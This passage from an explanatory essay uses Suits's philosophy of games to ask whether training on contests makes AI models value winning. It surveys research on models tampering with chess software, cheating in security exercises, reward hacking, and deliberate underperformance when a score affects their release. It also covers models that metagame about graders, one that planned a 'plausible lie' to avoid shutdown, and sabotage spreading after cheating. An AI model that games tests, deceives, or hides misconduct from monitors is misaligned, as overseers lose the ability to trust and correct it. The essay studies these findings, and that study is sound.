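| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims remained uncommon, and some of the changes are tiny. If the checker read one pitch for each of the 1,024 products, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is almost certainly not chance, while Llama's became less common with training. Populist rhetoric rose in both models, but about a quarter of the campaign statements contained it before training, and populist rhetoric isn't necessarily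 dishonest.

The improvement in persuasion seems real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the figure for the simulated customers.

It is less clear that winning required deception. After Qwen learned to copy winning sales pitches, the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, the largest proportional increase in the sales contest, but customers barely preferred its pitches (50.1%). El and Zou find a strong correlation between success and bad behaviour in eight of ten cases, but each case includes only an untrained model and two trained versions of it, and three points often fall near a line by chance. Training a model on its own writing might also cause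 some of the extra falsehoods, regardless of which messages the audience picks.

A model could learn all of this without valuing victory. Copying winners makes the model more likely to produce messages like the ones people chose, and the formula is the same whether or not the model understands that it had a rival. If audiences like a confident pitch, the model learns to write confidently, and confident writers sometimes make false claims. This explanation is closest to the proxy view. Text feedback, which teaches the model what its judges think, increased bad behaviour on average about as much as copying winners did, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour the reward view.

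Changing the audience would help to tell these accounts apart. Suppose a researcher tells the trained model that its next customers are engineers who check every specification and reject any pitch with an error in it. A model that aims to win over its customers should become more careful than it was before training, while one that has only picked up a boastful style should keep boasting. The test would show whether there is an aim behind the style, but not whether the model wants to win for its own sake, because a model that writes honestly for the engineers could still be after sales or reward.

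### Rewards for cooperation

Games can also teach models not to be ruthless. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One version of the training penalized the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, and another rewarded it for the two players' combined score.

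This training could undo a selfish strategy that the model had learned earlier in the same game, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple two-player games. The model evidently learned what the reward favoured, even in a game whose ordinary payoffs favour selfishness, so it is hard to attribute whatever El and Zou's models learned to competitive games as such. Even another small game with different payoffs differs a lot from the training game, and a conversation with a customer differs much more. A model that cooperates in all of these games may care about the other player, or it may have learned that certain kinds of answers score well.

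### Breaking the rules to reach the goal

In other experiments, researchers give a model a goal and see whether it follows the rules. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes one in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it interfered with the software that ran the game in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to do this in 36% of its 123 runs.

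Ward comments that the models pursued the objective they were given. They were told to win and had no realistic chance of doing so by playing chess. A model that wanted to win only by legal moves would have had no reason to tamper. The tampering could come from a model that wants the recorded result, one that expects credit for it, or one that is following an instruction too literally.

Computer security tests fit Suits's definition of a game more closely. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers, called the flag. Having the string is the prelusory goal. The rules limit which systems the model may attack and forbid quicker ways of getting the flag, as golf forbids carrying the ball. A contestant who enjoys these puzzles would be annoyed to come across the answer by accident.

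The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own exercises of this kind. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it takes an unintended shortcut to the goal and either falls outside the scope of the task or breaks the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates for five models, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor that searched the records probably missed some cases.

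More capable models cheated about as much as weaker ones from the same developer. AISI concludes that cheating depends a lot on how a developer trains its models. This is evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable agent will cheat once it has a goal, and a reason to look at what the training rewarded.

Suits's cheat knows the rule he is breaking, so a model that breaks a rule by mistake doesn't count as one. When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models called them wrong less than half the time. They often said that the action was allowed, and AISI thinks that they may sometimes have misunderstood. In other runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead anyway. These are the clearest cases of accepting the goal and rejecting the rules. In some runs, a model considered the same question and held back.

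Obeying the rules isn't good evidence that a model has the lusory attitude either. The rules of these exercises make the puzzle possible, but they also keep the model from attacking other people's computers. A model that obeys them may, like Suits's honest politician, have better reasons than keeping the contest interesting.

A setup mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying forbidden routes until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage. As in the chess experiment, the model had no permitted way to succeed, so its persistence is little evidence of how often it would cheat at a task it could complete fairly. It does show that the model didn't treat failure within the rules as acceptable.

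### Lower rates in some newer models

Some recent models cheat much less. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Not all recent models have rates this low. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose reports are also from November 2026, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Differences this large between developers support AISI's view that training matters a great deal.

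Gray Swan's figures can't be compared directly with AISI's because the tasks are too different. In one of Faisal's examples, someone asks an agent to free up space in shared storage, and the agent deletes a large file that another team is still using. The agent has no opponent to beat and no puzzle to solve. A model that has learned to do office work scrupulously might still cheat when told to win.

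Some evidence suggests this worry is reasonable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer took forbidden actions more often than two older OpenAI models in simulated security tests. The filters that normally block such actions were switched off. OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, or the same model may behave well on chores and badly when pursuing a flag.

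Low cheating rates can also mean that a model has recognized a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Adding the same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if other models react the same way, they will seem more honest in recognizable tests than they are elsewhere.

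### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments can show whether training on contests makes a model value winning, because reinforcement learning seems to increase rule-breaking even without a contest. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave the same tasks to closely related models trained with and without reinforcement learning. The tasks offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a step that checks the work, and the models trained with reinforcement learning took more of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning substantially increases how often models exploit flaws in their tasks. A model that starts to cheat after training on games might therefore have done the same after reinforcement learning on algebra problems.

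The research lacks a matched comparison, in which one copy of a model trains on contests, another trains on similar tasks that aren't contests, and both then take the same test outside games. Li and colleagues compared training on games with training on an equal amount of other reasoning, but they measured only test scores, and both copies were imitating a larger model at that stage. El and Zou checked for honesty but had no group that learned without competing.

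Matching the two kinds of training takes some care, because the algorithm in ordinary training already scores answers much as a contest would. In the method SPADE uses, a model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer by how far it is above or below the average. If two of four answers are right, the right ones count as +1 and the wrong ones as −1, as if they had won and lost a match. But the model doesn't read anything about rivals in ordinary training, so if contests teach something special, it probably comes from what the model reads and writes while it competes.

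El and Zou's sales task could be adapted to test this. One copy of the model would be told that it is competing with a rival seller, and would be trained on the pitches that customers prefer. A second would be trained in the same way but told only to write a good description. The difference between these two copies would be the effect of telling the model that it is competing. A third copy would be trained on a pitch chosen at random from each pair, to show how much of any change comes from training a model on its own writing.

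The test afterwards should have nothing to do with selling. For example, each copy could review another AI system's report, with an instruction to be fair and no reward for coming out ahead. A model that had come to value winning might criticize the other system's work unfairly or exaggerate its own. Researchers would have to give the original model the same test. If the effect were as small as the change in Llama's misleading sales pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, they would need roughly 36,000 reviews from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

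## Experiments on what language models are aiming at

Researchers need more than cheating rates to tell what a model is aiming at, so they have changed what models believe about their graders, read the reasoning that models write before they act, and trained models to cheat with and without permission.

Little of the training behind these experiments used games. Much of it used coding tasks, in which automatic tests determine whether each attempt passes, just as the rules of chess determine the result of a game. The experiments can therefore show how training on clear-cut outcomes affects a model, but not the added effect of having an opponent, because these tasks had none.

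### Two copies with opposite beliefs

If a grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users and a model that cares about the grader will behave the same way. Højmark and colleagues tell the two apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards. They avoid just stating the new belief in the prompt, because a capable model may not believe it or may suspect a test. In one hand-picked example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was told in its prompt that a grader and a user preferred different styles of code. It decided this was a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

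The researchers had a language model write thousands of fake news articles, company memos and textbooks set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained the model on about 9,200 of these. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate what it read.

Giving a model a single new belief isn't enough to show what it is aiming at. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model learns that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write them, it may still be aiming to please users, having assumed that they like comprehensions too. Similarly, in an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and used comprehensions.

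The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader wants a certain style, *f*, and that users want the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*),

where R is the share of programs written in style *f*. Suppose *f* is using comprehensions, and they appear in 70% of one copy's programs and 25% of the other's. The gap is then 45 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. A model that wrote comprehensions from habit would have a gap near zero, however often it wrote them.

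A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so Højmark and colleagues often measure the gap in log-odds instead. In this example, the gap is ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.25/0.75), or about 1.95.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always identified which party each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

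A tougher check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a narrow habit of using those tricks wouldn't explain the change in how they wrote lists.

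### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. These snapshots had no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law.

Later training snapshots of o3 favored the grader more strongly, on average, across 14 coding tests. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 had not just become more responsive to any authority in the documents. The increase was large on short Python tasks but small and uncertain on some of the other tests.

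A further experiment tested whether a model would break a promise in order to finish a coding task. The model needed a restricted tool for the task, but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

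| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Finishing the task is the closest equivalent to winning in this experiment. A model that valued finishing for its own sake would have broken its promise whatever it believed the grader rewarded. The late snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This supports the reward view over the winning view as applied to coding.

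The documents may also have made the model think more about honesty in general. The early snapshot broke its promise less often after reading either version. But a general push towards honesty wouldn't explain why the gap between the two beliefs grew so much during training. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

These results all come from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked. If it found no gap in a new model, that could mean either that the model was indifferent to graders or that the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

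### Approval as an end or a means

Højmark and colleagues state that their definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish terminal from instrumental pursuit of approval. A model that wants approval only to avoid retraining and a model that values approval for its own sake both do what they think the grader rewards, so the promise-breaking rates can't show which motive a model has.

Teaching a model another belief might help to show whether it values approval for its own sake or only as protection. Researchers could teach it that a grader scores its work but that a computer then deletes the scores, so they affect neither the model's training nor its release. If the model wants approval only as protection, it would have no reason to seek a high score. If it values approval for its own sake, it would still want one, although a strong habit of pleasing graders might produce the same behavior.

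Wanting approval is also hard to distinguish from wanting to win. Suppose a chess tournament announces that whoever gets checkmated wins. A player who then tries to get checkmated still wants to win. Likewise, the late o3 snapshot may have treated the grader as a referee and honesty as the new way to win. In a coding task, the grader's verdict may be the only result, so wanting to win and wanting approval can be the same.

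A model can win a chess game without satisfying the grader, because the rules determine who has won no matter what the grader prefers. Most of Højmark and colleagues' tests were coding tasks, but researchers could use the same method with chess. They could teach one copy of a model that graders reward wins and users prefer draws, and teach another copy the reverse. A model that valued winning for its own sake would try to win in both cases. A model that played to win out of habit would do the same, so the experiment would also have to vary what counts as a win.

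### Reasoning from outside the game

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose an action within it. For example, a player may have their character attack a troll with fire because the player has read the rulebook, even though the character has never seen a troll. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word for a model's reasoning about grading or monitoring that isn't part of the scenario it has been given.

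They studied the written reasoning of o3 during the same stage of training that Højmark and colleagues examined. In tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of runs in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though this stage of training included no such tasks. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test and in games.

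In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't just writing more. It also began to search its files for a grader and used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

Incentives affected this reasoning. In one version of a test, the model learned that a high score would block its release, and in another, that a low score would. Its references to evaluation increased during training in the first version but not in the second.

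OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table shows how often the model's reasoning included metagaming in three of the tests.

| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the test about records, misconduct also fell, from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its metagaming. When a high score would block release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In ordinary use, manual review confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns.

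Metagaming differs from reward-seeking, because a model can work out what a grader rewards and then ignore it. In one run, the model was not supposed to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would find out if it did, concluded that they would, and obeyed. This is not Suits's lusory attitude, because its reason for obeying was the monitoring.

A model that metagames to please a grader doesn't exactly match any of Suits's deviant players. The o3 snapshot that broke its promise to finish a task resembles his cheat, who rejects the rules but keeps the goal throughout. In a hand-picked example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late snapshot for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4, giving up the goal of the task as Suits's trifler does, but a trifler doesn't care about the score.

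The model in these examples keeps or drops both the rules and the goal according to what it thinks earns reward. It consistently accepts only what Suits calls the institution, which here means the grading. Of Suits's characters, it most resembles the poker player who cheats for the money. A model that underperforms to secure its release is more like the badminton pairs at the 2012 Olympics. They were triflers in one match, which they tried to lose because they cared about the tournament and wanted easier opponents later.

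### Cheating that spreads

Learning to cheat at one kind of task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described training a model on coding tasks with faulty tests, which a program could pass without solving the problem, and making sure the model knew about the faults. After learning to cheat, the model began to cooperate with malicious users and pretend to comply with safety rules, which its training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

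The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a sample of a model's private reasoning after it was asked about its goals. The model reasoned that admitting its real aim, hacking Anthropic's servers, would get it shut down, so it prepared a "plausible lie" about wanting to help people.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed one line of the training prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. When the prompt strictly forbade cheating, models that learned to cheat anyway became more likely to lie and commit sabotage.

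The researchers compare this to the party game Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and have to lie about it. People who lie during the game don't usually come to see themselves as dishonest, and their friends still trust them the next day.

Inoculation prompting means giving a model permission or instructions to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested it on an open model, Llama 3.3, with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that cheated with permission scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. But Jose and Stastny note that a group at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

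### A disposable end or a changed association

The Mafia comparison suggests that the model treats cheating as a disposable end, which it pursues only while it has permission. A simpler explanation is that permission changes what the model associates with cheating. In most of a model's training text, people who cheat are likely to do other bad things too. Training a model to cheat may therefore make it more like a bad person in general, unless the prompt gives an innocent reason for the cheating.

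Jose and Stastny's main experiment tested a version of the simpler explanation. Before teaching Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 fake documents that described cheating on coding tests as a useful way for developers to find flaws. One document retold the story of the boat that circled for targets instead of finishing its race, and presented it as the start of a valuable safety method. Afterwards, the model's answers described cheating favourably, even when someone argued back, and were more lenient about the model's own cheating.

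After they learned to cheat, these models behaved worse than the models that had never seen the documents, so a more favourable view of cheating was not enough to stop the spread. On a combined measure of misconduct from 0 to 1, their training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary cheating models. Permission in the prompt still reduced their misconduct, though one of the wordings worked unreliably.

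Fake documents can create new associations. When Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat judged actions that way more often. But the researchers conclude that the documents were too weak to override the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. The model may have learned to describe cheating as harmless while keeping that link, so the result doesn't rule out that changing the link would matter. It does show that a model's stated opinion of cheating doesn't reliably predict how cheating will affect it.

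The method might also work for a reason that has little to do with Mafia. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples that combined a useful skill with a bad habit. In one set, the user suggested an answer to each maths problem and was always right, so a model could learn to agree with users instead of doing the maths. Adding an explicit request for the bad habit to the training prompts made the models less likely to show it later. Wichers and colleagues suggest that if a model already misbehaves when told to, training does little to make it misbehave more. In line with this, prompts that produced more of the bad habit before training were generally better at preventing it afterwards.

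Some of the benefit may also come from always using the same prompt, so that the model ties the habit to those words. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* investigated this by repeating seven earlier set-ups and, according to Africa and Holmes (2026) in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, attributed part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. Africa and Holmes also report that meaningless prompts had not worked very well in earlier research, so the prompt's meaning seems to matter too.

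### When the misconduct comes back

The behaviour most like pursuing a disposable end appeared in an experiment with a number puzzle. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small models that could solve the puzzle by arithmetic or exploit a loophole in the program that checked their answers. While their training prompt pointed out the loophole, they exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed that part of the prompt, the models almost entirely stopped cheating.

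A person who bluffs at poker and then tells the truth at dinner behaves this way. But a model that had only learned to follow the prompt would produce the same result without caring about the puzzle. To show that the model had aimed to pass the check, the researchers would have to close the loophole and see whether it looked for another.

A player should also take up a disposable end again only when the game resumes. Hearing "We are not playing Mafia" doesn't make people start lying about their role. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models often fail this test. They trained GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When later asked to answer in that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

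A model trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never adopted one once the prompt was removed. It did so nearly 100% of the time when the prompt was restored, and fairly often when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better, so this is an example of what can happen rather than what usually happens.

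*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that when the cue was an invented word, prompts that negated it often still brought out misconduct. These models seem to respond more to the wording of the prompt than to whether it gives permission.

The behavior that returns with the training prompt can also go beyond what the prompt covers. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the training prompt told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious mistakes and to be truthful and helpful about everything else. With that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to about 22% of open-ended questions unrelated to trivia. By contrast, a person who starts a new round of Mafia will lie about being in the mafia but won't usually give friends harmful advice.

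Camp worries that playing Monopoly makes people quicker to exploit others outside the game. The spread of misconduct in these models is a stronger version of the same problem.

Anthropic's models may be less prone to this than the ones Dubiński and colleagues studied, because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, whereas the trivia model had learned from another model's answers. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written itself, the rate of misaligned answers under the training prompt fell from about 22% to about 12%, and there were none under a prompt with the opposite meaning. That is closer to how a Mafia player behaves. But the same change did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

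Inoculation has other limits. Wichers and colleagues point out that developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and that longer training sometimes weakens the protection. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that more complex traits need more detailed prompts. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that the method rarely teaches models to correct a user's false claim.

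Anthropic has nonetheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes. Africa and Holmes were concerned that anyone can bring the behaviour back by typing an English prompt, so they replaced the prompt with a new token (a unit of text) that users cannot type. They trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports with this token present, then removed it before testing. With an existing version of inoculation, typing the English prompt made the model Qwen give misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% with the new token.

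Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the bad behaviour instead of deleting it. They used each model's internal parameters to search for prompts that would bring back the reckless advice, and recovered much of it in two of three models, but not in Qwen. Unlike Nguyen's striving player, who drops the aim of winning, those two models still had the behaviour, but the usual triggers no longer set it off.
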